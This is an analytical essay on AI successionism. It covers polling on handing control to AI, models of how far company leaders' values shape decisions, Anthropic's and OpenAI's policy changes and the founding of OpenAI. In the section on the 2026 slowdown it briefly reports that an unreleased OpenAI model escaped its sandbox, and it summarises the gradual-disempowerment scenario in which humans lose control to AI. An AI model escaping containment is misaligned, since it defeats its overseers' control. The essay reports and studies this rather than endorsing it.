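No survey of AI developers from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked whether human extinction would be acceptable. A pollster could easily ask staff, anonymously, whether it would be acceptable for humans to die out if conscious, wiser AIs took their place, then repeat the question with "peacefully" added and again with "by force". Recording each respondent's seniority would also help. Until somebody does this, any claim that almost no developers hold the view, or that all of them do, is a guess.

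### What the public wants

Much better numbers exist for the public, though they mostly concern handover. In November 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans, chosen to represent the country's adults, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reported the results:

| Position | Share of US adults |
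|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans making all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

These are Teslo's short descriptions of the questions, and the full wording could matter a lot. For example, "all major decisions" might make respondents think of a declaration of war or a hospital's choice of scanner. Teslo also takes a position in the same essay, arguing that there may be a case for pausing AI development. Anyone relying on a particular figure should first check the exact question and who paid for the poll.

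The button question is a good example of how wording can affect poll results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Two months later, 58 per cent told Blue Rose they would press the button to stop it. Opinion may have hardened in between, but people who wanted slower development had to choose between stopping AI and leaving it alone.

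Blue Rose has also faced an accusation of bias. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, attacked one of the firm's earlier AI reports as a messaging document for the Democratic Party, noting that the report's last slide was about which rhetoric "increases support for Democrats". That complaint concerns a different poll and doesn't show that the November figures are wrong, but it is a reason to want a second source. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* provides one. In its survey, 72 per cent of US adults had used a major AI tool, yet people still preferred humans to make the consequential decisions, so this preference isn't simply a dislike of the technology.

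Polls that ask directly about superintelligence give similar results. In an earlier round of online polling, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked whether AI would be mostly beneficial or mostly harmful to people if it became more intelligent than humans, and only 17 per cent chose beneficial. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

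The 68 per cent of adults who want humans in charge can't be compared directly with the 30 to 40 per cent of safety people said to favour handover, because the figures come from different questions and the second may not come from a survey at all. The builders may well differ from everyone else on this, but these figures don't establish it. The 32 per cent of adults outside Blue Rose's majority don't all support AI rule, because polls like this usually include many people who are unsure. On the question about a world without work, 65 per cent were against it, 20 per cent were in favour and 15 per cent didn't know. A fair comparison would require asking the staff of a frontier company Blue Rose's questions, word for word.

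### From a share of people to a share of power

Even if the sceptics are right that only a few per cent of insiders are successionists, those few could still have influence, because the group that decides whether a company trains or releases a model may be quite small. One reader, commenting on the copy of Critch's post at the forum LessWrong (*My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*), found some comfort in the fact that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power. That is surely true of the world as a whole, but most of those people will never take part in a company's decisions about training or release.

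Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 5 per cent of insiders hold the view, and that a company's ten leaders are drawn at random from those insiders, so their opinions are independent of one another. Each leader then has a 95 per cent chance of not holding the view, and the chance that none of the ten holds it is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent. That leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one leader is a successionist.

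The chance that a majority of the ten hold the view is only about 3 in a million. The chance that six particular people all hold it is 0.05 to the sixth power, or about 1.6 in a hundred million. Multiplying that by the chance that the other four don't hold it and by the 210 ways to choose the six, then adding the even smaller chances of seven or more, gives the total. The next table repeats the calculation for the two ends of Critch's range.

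| Share of insiders who hold the view | Chance of at least one among ten leaders | Chance of a majority (six or more) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10% | about 1 in 5 billion |
| 5% | about 40% | about 3 in a million |
| 10% | about 65% | about 1 in 7,000 |

On these assumptions, the reply that the view is rare is fairly strong. At least one company in the industry quite likely has a successionist among its top decision-makers, but nine colleagues can outvote that person.

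This result assumes that every leader has one vote. If a founder holds most of the voting shares, the opinions of the other nine count for much less, and the chance that a successionist controls the company is the chance that the founder is one. At 5 per cent, that is about 18,000 times the chance that successionists form a majority of the ten leaders. With five such companies, the chance that a successionist controls at least one is roughly 23 per cent. The other leaders could still argue or resign, so a founder with voting control might not always get their way.

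Nobody needs to assume 5 per cent for real founders and investors, because they can be asked. Vox names several as evidence that the view has powerful supporters. Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. He has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Sam Altman told Verdon online, "you cannot outaccelerate me".

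This is decent evidence that people with a lot of money like the movement, but poor evidence that they would accept human extinction. Altman's line is a boast about speed, and many people who publicly identify with a movement have never read its stranger documents. Verdon is the only one of the four whose quoted words mention replacement, and they stop short of accepting it. Counting all four as powerful successionists would repeat the error of counting everyone who attended the symposium.

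The assumption that leaders are a random draw is just as doubtful. Companies hire people their staff already know, and some candidates apply because they share the founders' ideas about what AI is for. Suppose that seven companies in eight have no successionists, and the eighth recruits from a circle in which 40 per cent of people are successionists. The overall share is still 5 per cent. Because the successionists are concentrated in one company in eight, the chance that a company picked at random has at least one among its ten leaders falls from 40 per cent to 12. But the chance that most of its leaders are successionists rises from about 3 in a million to about 1 in 50.

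Nobody has shown that any frontier company recruits like this for successionism, but there is reason to think that opinion in the industry is uneven. According to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the tension pushing some people towards successionism grows stronger the closer they are, in time and social circle, to the most advanced work. If that's right, the view should be more common among those nearest the decisions than among AI developers in general, and Critch's range could be too low for them.

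*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, says that the moral beliefs of AI company employees are far from representative of the wider population, and that a large fraction are utilitarians or lean heavily that way. Utilitarians want to maximise total wellbeing across all beings that can feel, so one might conclude that a galaxy of blissful AIs would be worth risking humanity for. Most utilitarians probably don't draw that conclusion, and many of them work on AI safety because they're horrified by the thought of extinction. So a company that hires people for their moral seriousness could end up with an unusual number of either successionists or people determined to stop them.

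## Testing whether profit and competition explain the behaviour

The sceptics' argument from competition doesn't depend on how many successionists there are. Even a successionist founder with voting control does no extra harm if the market would have pushed anyone else in that position to make the same decisions.

### Opposed philosophies, similar companies

The heads of the frontier companies give very different accounts of what AI is for. Musk has called humanity a bootloader, and Altman thinks people will have to merge with machines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls joining the field in 2014 to speed up the search for medical treatments. Yet within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Musk's xAI had all announced chatbots, and they have competed for many of the same customers since. Nobody could tell from the products and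 their release dates alone which founder held which view of human extinction.

The usual explanation is that a cautious company falls behind its competitors. If it holds back its best model for a year, it has less money for the next training run, and researchers who want to work on the largest experiments leave for a rival. If this happens a few times, the company no longer trains frontier models, and its leader's scruples protect nobody. The market also influences who becomes a leader, since someone who thinks superintelligence shouldn't exist is unlikely to found a company to build it.

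Similar behaviour among AI leaders is weaker evidence that profit and competition drive them than it looks, because they also share some beliefs, such as that very powerful AI is possible and that it would be better for their own company to build it than for another to. If those beliefs keep the race going, the leaders' convictions matter a great deal, even though those convictions aren't successionist. Release dates are also a crude measure of behaviour, since they would barely distinguish a leader who held back a dangerous model for three months from one who didn't.

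Competition can also push companies towards caution. When recruits choose Anthropic over other companies, Amodei asks them to tell those companies which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them. He says the companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible because good researchers are scarce, but he is describing his own strategy and has an incentive to believe it works. He also concedes that it works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

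### Losing control without anyone wanting it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could permanently lose control, and perhaps die out, without a coup or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

They argue first that economies serve people fairly well today because they depend on people's work and spending. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. People get most of the money they spend by working. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the money stops going mainly to workers, and what they want to buy matters less. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters than one funded by taxes on their wages. The companies earning those profits can also spend some of them on influencing politicians and public opinion, which makes it harder for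 the state to intervene.

Somebody could refuse at each step, but refusing puts them at a competitive disadvantage. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. Employing people also involves minimum wages and social security contributions, while AI systems have few equivalent costs. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that those who resist the pressure "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". People also speed up the process by anticipating it, because few want to spend ten years training for a job that they expect a machine to take soon.

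In the milder version of this future, humans stay rich through investments or state benefits but no longer control anything. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs, even as the economy booms.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and similar ones, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. That is a lot to assume, because mass unemployment would make many voters furious, and governments do sometimes stop every firm in a market from doing something profitable. Where a ban on child labour is enforced, for example, clothing companies don't have to employ children to keep up with local competitors. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that AI would also erode the state's willingness to impose such rules, and they admit that nobody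 has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that successionists are harmless, any more than the existence of lightning makes arsonists harmless.

### OpenAI's change of structure

One way to test the argument is to look at companies that tried to protect a principle from commercial pressure. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 because donations couldn't pay for the computing power it wanted. The non-profit's board kept control, and the company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that to go to the non-profit.

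Investors later wanted OpenAI to have a more conventional corporate structure. When the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, it reserved the right to cut it to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI had already proposed a plan in December 2024 under which the non-profit would have given up control. It dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

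The restructuring, completed in October 2025, removed the cap on returns and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model.

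Investors got their way on returns, while the non-profit kept formal control, which two public officials had pressed for. This supports the sceptics, but it also shows that the state, as well as profit and competition, can constrain a leader. It doesn't show whether Altman was pressured into the change. He may have wanted the new structure as much as his investors did, and a different chief executive might have accepted less money and a smaller company. Sceptics would answer that the smaller company might have dropped out of the race, leaving others to make the decisions.

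### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made its principle a public promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, issued in September 2023, which set out the safeguards its models would need at each level of ability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, in which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that situation.

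Anthropic dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. In a statement to Business Insider, reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also said that politicians had turned against regulation, and that the strictest safeguards looked very hard for one company to achieve alone, citing the research organisation RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

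That last reason has little to do with rivals. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if nobody could build a safeguard. It rewrote the policy before reaching that point.

The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and presents the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which companies that each act sensibly on their own produce a bad result for all. If one developer stops and the others carry on with weak protections, the careless developers set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed its policy in response to competition it expected rather than competition it was already losing.

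The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two cases. Both involve highly capable models, roughly those that could replace the company's own researchers or that have doubled the speed of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. If all its serious competitors have strong protections, it will delay until its own match theirs. Anthropic clarified in April that it also remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

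In the first case, the length of the delay depends on the size of the lead. This is almost exactly what the argument from competition predicts, and it comes from a company whose leaders are among the most worried in the industry. But a company that simply wanted to keep going would give the same explanation. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and some have concluded that safety promises from AI companies are worthless.

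The new policy relies more on public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Anthropic has met some of them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, it finished an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards against biological weapons. That work is useful, but meeting a goal like this requires a much smaller sacrifice than keeping a promise to stop training.

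### Beliefs that follow conduct

In an October 2025 essay, Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that successionism arose to excuse work people were already doing. He says people who build AI experience cognitive dissonance, the strain of holding conflicting thoughts, because they know their work may be dangerous but want to be the heroes of their own stories. An idea that relieves this strain will tend to spread, whether or not it is true.

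Kulveit thinks people put successionism together from ideas already in circulation: that humanity is deeply flawed, that moral progress means caring about ever more kinds of beings, and that nobody can resist the direction of history. These ideas allow an engineer who is risking everybody's lives to see himself as helping to create something better.

This account is hard to test, and it is suspiciously convenient for people who dislike successionism. One could explain fear of AI in the same way, as the thrill of knowing a terrible secret. Kulveit argues that successionism needs such an explanation more than most beliefs do, because it doesn't help anyone predict or do anything and hardly any philosophers endorse it. Guilt about one's job can't account for successionists outside the industry, such as Ginevra Davis, though Kulveit lists other sources of discomfort that might affect her, including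 sadness at the thought of humans becoming obsolete. Part of his account implies that most successionists in the industry started work on AI before they adopted the view, and a survey could check this.

But a rationalisation can still keep people from stopping. A smoker who decides that the medical studies are rubbish didn't take up smoking for that reason, but he is now less likely to give up. Kulveit himself calls successionism dangerous because it provides "moral cover" for things people would otherwise recognise as evil. An engineer might report a worrying test result or argue for a delay while he still feels uneasy, but might not once he has made his peace with extinction.

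### What studies of other companies have found

Management researchers have long asked how often leaders have a real choice. In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar studied this by following about 500 top executives who had spent at least three years at each of two or more large American companies between 1969 and 1999. Suppose a finance chief who borrowed little at one firm moves to another, which then starts to borrow less. If the economy and the new firm's circumstances don't explain the change, it probably reflects the finance chief's own caution.

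Bertrand and Schoar could explain, on average, a little more than four percentage points more of the variation in company policy when they took into account who the managers were. Managers seemed to matter more for some decisions, including acquisitions, dividends and cost cutting. The increase is more substantial than it sounds because much of the total variation comes from lasting differences between companies that no manager could remove, such as a steelmaker needing more machinery than a law firm.

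A more serious problem is that companies don't hire at random. A board that has already decided to cut costs will look for a cost cutter, who then gets the credit. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce, in *Managers with and without Style* (2013), tried to avoid this problem by studying chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to the company's plans, such as death, illness or ordinary retirement. If bosses impose their own style, company policy should change more than usual after such departures, but it didn't. They also found that the statistical test in the earlier work could produce significant manager effects even after they scrambled the data so that managers moved to firms at random.

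They did find unusually large changes in policy after other departures, such as dismissals. The changes were larger where the board probably had more candidates to choose from, which suggests that leaders do differ and that boards pick the kind they want. A successionist chief executive might therefore change a company's course mainly because the board wanted it changed that way, in which case the directors deserve as much scrutiny as the chief executive.

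Neither study looked at moral or political beliefs, but *Political Ideologies of CEOs* (2013), by M. K. Chin, Donald Hambrick and Linda Treviño, did. It measured the politics of 249 chief executives by their donations in the ten years before they took the job, and compared this with ratings of how their companies treated staff, communities and the environment. Companies led by liberals improved more on these ratings than companies led by conservatives. The gap was wider where the chief executive had more power relative to the other top managers. Liberals also kept such efforts going after poor financial results, whereas conservatives tended to pursue them only when the company could afford it.

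The timing of the donations helps with Kulveit's problem, because nobody adopts a political view to excuse decisions they will make as chief executive years later. It doesn't rule out selection, since a board that wants a greener company may well hire a liberal chief executive. Expressing values by sponsoring a recycling scheme also costs a company much less than expressing them by holding back its main product.

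Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein offered a way to reconcile such findings in *Managerial Discretion* (1987). They argued that leaders matter a lot in some settings and hardly at all in others, depending on the industry, the organisation and the person. Leaders have more choice in a fast-growing market with varied products than in a regulated utility, and less choice when they face heavy fixed investment, powerful outsiders or a watchful board. In a later study of 100 companies in computers, chemicals and natural gas distribution (1990), the two found that a top team's tenure was linked to how far the company stuck to its strategy, most strongly where managers had the most discretion.

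Frontier AI has features of both kinds. The market is growing quickly and nobody knows which products will succeed, which gives leaders more freedom. But the companies depend on enormous investments in chips and data centres and on a small number of backers, which limits that freedom. Several of the companies are also run by founders. A founder has no predecessor to compare with, and often has more power than the hired managers in these studies, so the small average effects may understate what someone like Musk can do.

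### A model of the decision to delay

An example with invented numbers can show when a leader's values would change the outcome. Suppose each month of delay costs a company 1 unit and cuts the risk of human extinction by 0.2 percentage points. Human survival is worth 1,000 units. The leader gives that value a weight w, where 1 means counting it in full and 0 means ignoring it.

A month's delay is worth 0.002 × 1,000, or 2 units, to humanity. The leader counts this as 2w and delays only if 2w is more than the 1 unit he loses by delaying, so w has to exceed 0.5.

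If rivals allow no delay, w has no effect. If they allow six months, a leader with a w of 0.6 delays for all six and a leader with a w of 0.4 doesn't delay. At 0.2 percentage points a month, the difference in extinction risk is 1.2 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that is 96 million expected deaths.

A successionist and a person who cares only about money behave the same in this model because both have a w near zero, so replacing one with the other gains nothing. Successionist belief does damage only if the person would otherwise have had a w above 0.5. Two leaders with weights of 0.6 and 0.9 would also behave identically, so leaders can disagree a good deal about humanity while their companies act the same.

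The threshold moves when the circumstances change, as the next table shows with more invented figures.

| Circumstances | Monthly cost to the company | Monthly cut in risk | Weight needed to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company delays alone and keeps its influence | 1 unit | 0.2 points | More than 0.5 |
| A careless rival takes the lead | 1 unit | 0.05 points | More than 2 |
| All the companies delay together | 0.2 units | 0.2 points | More than 0.1 |
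| Delay pleases investors and customers | Less than 0 | 0.2 points | None |

Anthropic argued for rewriting its policy by pointing to the risk of a careless rival. If a leader would stop only with a weight of 2 on human survival, they would have to value it at twice its worth, so even a leader who cares about it fully would continue. When all the companies delay together, none loses ground to the others, and a leader who would never stop alone may be glad to stop with everyone else. Even a leader who welcomes human replacement would delay if it were profitable.

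The model values human survival at only 1,000 units, which makes a reckless leader's choice easier to justify. If a month's delay cost $1 billion, survival would be worth $1 trillion, less than a hundredth of what the world produces in a year. If survival were worth 100,000 units instead, the threshold for delaying alone would fall from 0.5 to 0.005, and hardly anyone cares that little about the human race. So when a leader who could delay refuses to, the most likely reason may be a factual belief, such as that delay would barely reduce the risk or that a rival would do worse. Successionism could still make such beliefs more attractive, because someone who doesn't mind humans being replaced has less reason to check them.

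The model also counts every month of extra safety work as equally useful, which is unlikely. The work probably uncovers more problems in the first month than in the sixth.

### What the 2026 calls for a slowdown suggest

In 2026 the companies' leaders gave some evidence of how free they are to slow down despite profit and competition. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that over nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development, even if it meant less growth. Amodei had called for a slowdown a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Altman and Musk soon said they agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the United States seek an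 agreement with China.

He followed this on 30 November with an outline for legislation that included a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also praised competition for driving progress and giving people choice.

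One would expect leaders caught in a race to say roughly this. They want to slow down if everyone else does, as in the third row of the table. A leader with complete freedom could slow down without asking anybody, and one who welcomed the race would have no reason to ask.

The calls may also be self-serving. Large companies can afford inspectors and lawyers that newcomers can't, so strict rules might protect them from competition. Warning that a product could escape human control is also a good way to advertise its power. And companies give up nothing by supporting a law that may never pass. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compares Altman's worries to a headline from the satirical newspaper The Onion: "If only there was someone who could do something about it." Anthropic's July policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary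 paperwork, which is some evidence that it isn't trying to burden them with rules. But the recommendation is in a footnote and commits Anthropic to nothing.

The actions each company took alone are better evidence. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes what seems to be the same delay but dates it to September, and notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

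Anthropic's delay is more telling because the company says no incident prompted it. It put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may extend the delay if its security and alignment work hasn't progressed enough. It is also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic should lose less time than the full length of the delay, because smaller-scale research continues and Amodei expects it to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

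Anthropic had only just listed its shares on the stock market, so investors could have responded to the delay by selling immediately. Instead, the shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors would never tolerate a delay. The rise doesn't establish that caution is profitable. Other things may have moved the price, including weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption, and one morning is too soon to tell how many customers Anthropic will lose over the six weeks.

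Amodei's proposed waiting periods give a rough idea of how tightly he thinks competition constrains Anthropic. He wants the law to make every company wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic will try only 14 days by itself. If he means both figures, he believes competition lets Anthropic wait only about a sixth to a quarter as long as he thinks the whole industry should. A cynic would say that a company offers 14 days when it wants credit for caution without giving up much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, finds evidence for both views. He thinks the company sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to do admirable things and at other times deeply disappoints him.

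On this evidence, the leaders of frontier companies can delay a model by weeks, and perhaps by a few months, so competition does not dictate everything they do. But none of them has shown that a company could stop for a year and stay at the frontier. Their influence over regulation may matter more than their ability to delay a model. If a law bound all the companies, each would lose much less by delaying, and most leaders who care at all about human survival would have reason to accept it. A committed successionist would lack that reason, and might use the company's money and lobbyists to defeat the law.

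## Cases in which a leader's philosophy changed a company's course

A leader who is free to choose may still do what any competitor would have done, so it helps to look at particular decisions. Four tests can suggest whether a philosophy shaped one:

1. The leader stated the philosophy before making the decision.
2. The decision cost the leader or the company money or a competitive advantage.
3. Commercial motives explain the decision less well than the philosophy does.
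4. Documents or testimony from the time link the two.

The first test rules out beliefs that people adopt to excuse what they have already done, which is how Kulveit explains successionism. The next two sound alike but can have different results, because someone who invests $10 million in a start-up bears a cost while hoping to get the money back many times over. The last matters because founders retell their company's story for years and tend to make it more heroic.

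A decision that passes all four tests probably wasn't made only for business reasons. It may still have been a bad decision, because the tests measure motive, not results.

### The quarrel over DeepMind

Elon Musk seems to have got his fear of AI from Demis Hassabis, who was building it as a co-founder of the London company DeepMind. According to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), the two met in 2012, and Hassabis warned Musk that machines might surpass people and decide to dispose of them. Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor the company. He also began raising the danger with Larry Page, at whose house he often stayed.

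According to Isaacson, the argument culminated at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans, since that would only be the next stage of evolution, and called Musk a "specist" for favouring his own kind. At the end of that year, Musk heard that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise money to stop the sale. They also spent an hour on Skype with Hassabis, and Musk told him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." Google bought the company anyway in January 2014.

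Sources disagree about the date of the quarrel. Musk's lawyers also gave 2013 in the *Complaint* (2024) that began his legal campaign against OpenAI, but they probably took the date from Isaacson, because they quoted one of Isaacson's summarising sentences as if Musk had spoken it. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* follows the New York Times in placing the insult at Musk's 44th birthday party, in 2015. Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026) reports that Musk, testifying in April 2026, dated it to a meeting in 2015. His lawyers' *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) recounts the history of DeepMind and OpenAI in its background section without mentioning the insult.

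If Page first used the word in 2015, it can't be why Musk tried to block a sale more than a year earlier. The two men may have had much the same argument at both parties, and a person could easily confuse the two evenings a decade later. If Isaacson is right about those late-night conversations, the disagreement began before 2015.

So Musk probably held the view before he acted on it, but it is harder to say whether it drove him. Owning DeepMind would have protected humanity from Page, as Musk saw it, but it would also have given Musk one of the best AI companies in the world. The attempt failed, so nobody knows what he would have paid for the company or done with it. The remark about Larry could reflect fear of his friend's philosophy or a wish to keep his friend from winning, and it comes from recollections that Isaacson published almost ten years later.

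### OpenAI's founding emails

Musk told the jury that "the reason OpenAI exists" was that Page had called him a speciesist. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports a harsher version of the conversation from the same testimony. Musk said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived.

That would leave no doubt that Page was a successionist. But Isaacson's account of the party includes nothing so blunt, and by the time Musk gave his own account under oath, he was suing a competitor and presenting himself as humanity's defender. The oath gives his account some weight, but it doesn't make his memory of a conversation from 2013 or 2015 more reliable.

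The emails are better evidence. Many became public through the lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. On 24 June, Altman sent a fuller plan for a lab that would build the first general AI, treat safety as a "first-class requirement" and leave the technology in the hands of a foundation. Musk replied "Agree on all" the same day.

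Musk turned 44 four days later. If the insult came at that birthday, he had already agreed to help start OpenAI when he heard it. His explanation would be consistent with an insult at an earlier meeting in 2015 or at the 2013 party, but it also leaves out that somebody else proposed the company.

Altman's stated views on AI also shaped OpenAI. In 2015, before approaching Musk, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, as Musk's lawyers pointed out in the first complaint. He also said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies," a well-known remark that Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* dates to the months before he co-founded OpenAI.

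None of the founding emails from 2015 mentions Page, and when they mention Google, it is usually about its lead in AI. In April 2016 Musk explained in writing why AI's power should be spread widely and "not controlled by any one company or person", then added, "That is why we created OpenAI." Two months earlier he had told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". These documents directly link the founding to the belief that no single company should control such a powerful technology. A person could hold that belief without ever having encountered a successionist.

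Companies also fear monopolies for ordinary commercial reasons. Musk's lawyers wrote in the 2024 complaint that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that is intelligent across as wide a range of tasks as a human, would make competing with Google nearly impossible. Idealism also helped with hiring. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to "attract top talent". He replied "Yup" when Ilya Sutskever, a leading scientist he had recruited from Google, wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI could stop sharing its science as it got closer to AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the meantime.

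A noble mission attracts only people who care about having one. OpenAI's founding staff first accepted salaries of $175,000, when Facebook was paying one researcher $800,000 a year, mostly in shares. Brockman reckoned that Sutskever had in effect contributed millions by giving up what he could have earned at Google, which may make his financial sacrifice the clearest of anyone's, including Musk's.

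Musk gave OpenAI roughly $38 million in donations and rent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. That is less than 4 per cent of the $1 billion he first pledged. In November 2015 he insisted on announcing the $1 billion figure because $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending.

Musk's conduct in 2017 seems much harder to explain by his philosophy. By then the founders were discussing a for-profit company. Musk wanted between 50 and 60 per cent of the shares and said he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected that to change quickly. Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, told him that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship and that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. Musk called this the final straw. Early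 in 2018 he backed a plan to attach OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, and in February he left the board.

At the trial, each side accused the other of wanting money and power. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk said AI would be safe only if nobody was trying to profit from it, then conceded that his own AI company was run for profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes". The jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours because he had filed them too late, and did not rule on their merits, Fortune (2026) reports.

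The fight over shares shows what Musk wanted in 2017, but it is weaker evidence of what he wanted in 2015. Someone who only wanted profit would be unlikely to have started with a non-profit that planned to share its research, although Musk suggested as early as November 2015 that an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it might work better. He also kept worrying about Google after he left OpenAI's board. In December 2018, ten months after leaving, he wrote to OpenAI's leaders that humanity's future was unfortunately "in the hands of Demis", in an email listed in The Tech Emails Files. By then he had no OpenAI shares to promote, though he did have a grievance.

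Musk and Altman both seem to have sincerely feared what Google might do with AI, and each also seems to have liked the idea of being in charge instead. Page's remark may have sharpened Musk's fear, but it doesn't seem to have ended their friendship by itself. Fortune (2023) attributes the break to the hiring of Sutskever, and Musk testified that Page never spoke to him again after that.

### DeepMind's terms of sale

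Musk wasn't the only person worried about Google owning DeepMind. At the time of the sale, Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* reported that Google was to set up an ethics board as part of the deal so that it would not abuse the technology. The headline of Afflictor's *An Ethics Board Will Have The Authority*, a post that quotes Ars Technica, described a board with the power to determine how Google could use AI research. If that was accurate, Google had agreed to let a board limit how it used technology it had bought for half a billion dollars.

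Hassabis had described the danger to Musk two years before the sale, so he didn't invent the concern for the deal. It is unknown whether insisting on an ethics board cost the founders money. Facebook had also been in serious talks to buy DeepMind, and it's unclear why those talks failed. The founders may have turned down more money because Facebook wouldn't accept a board, or Google may simply have made the better offer, in which case the board may have cost them nothing.

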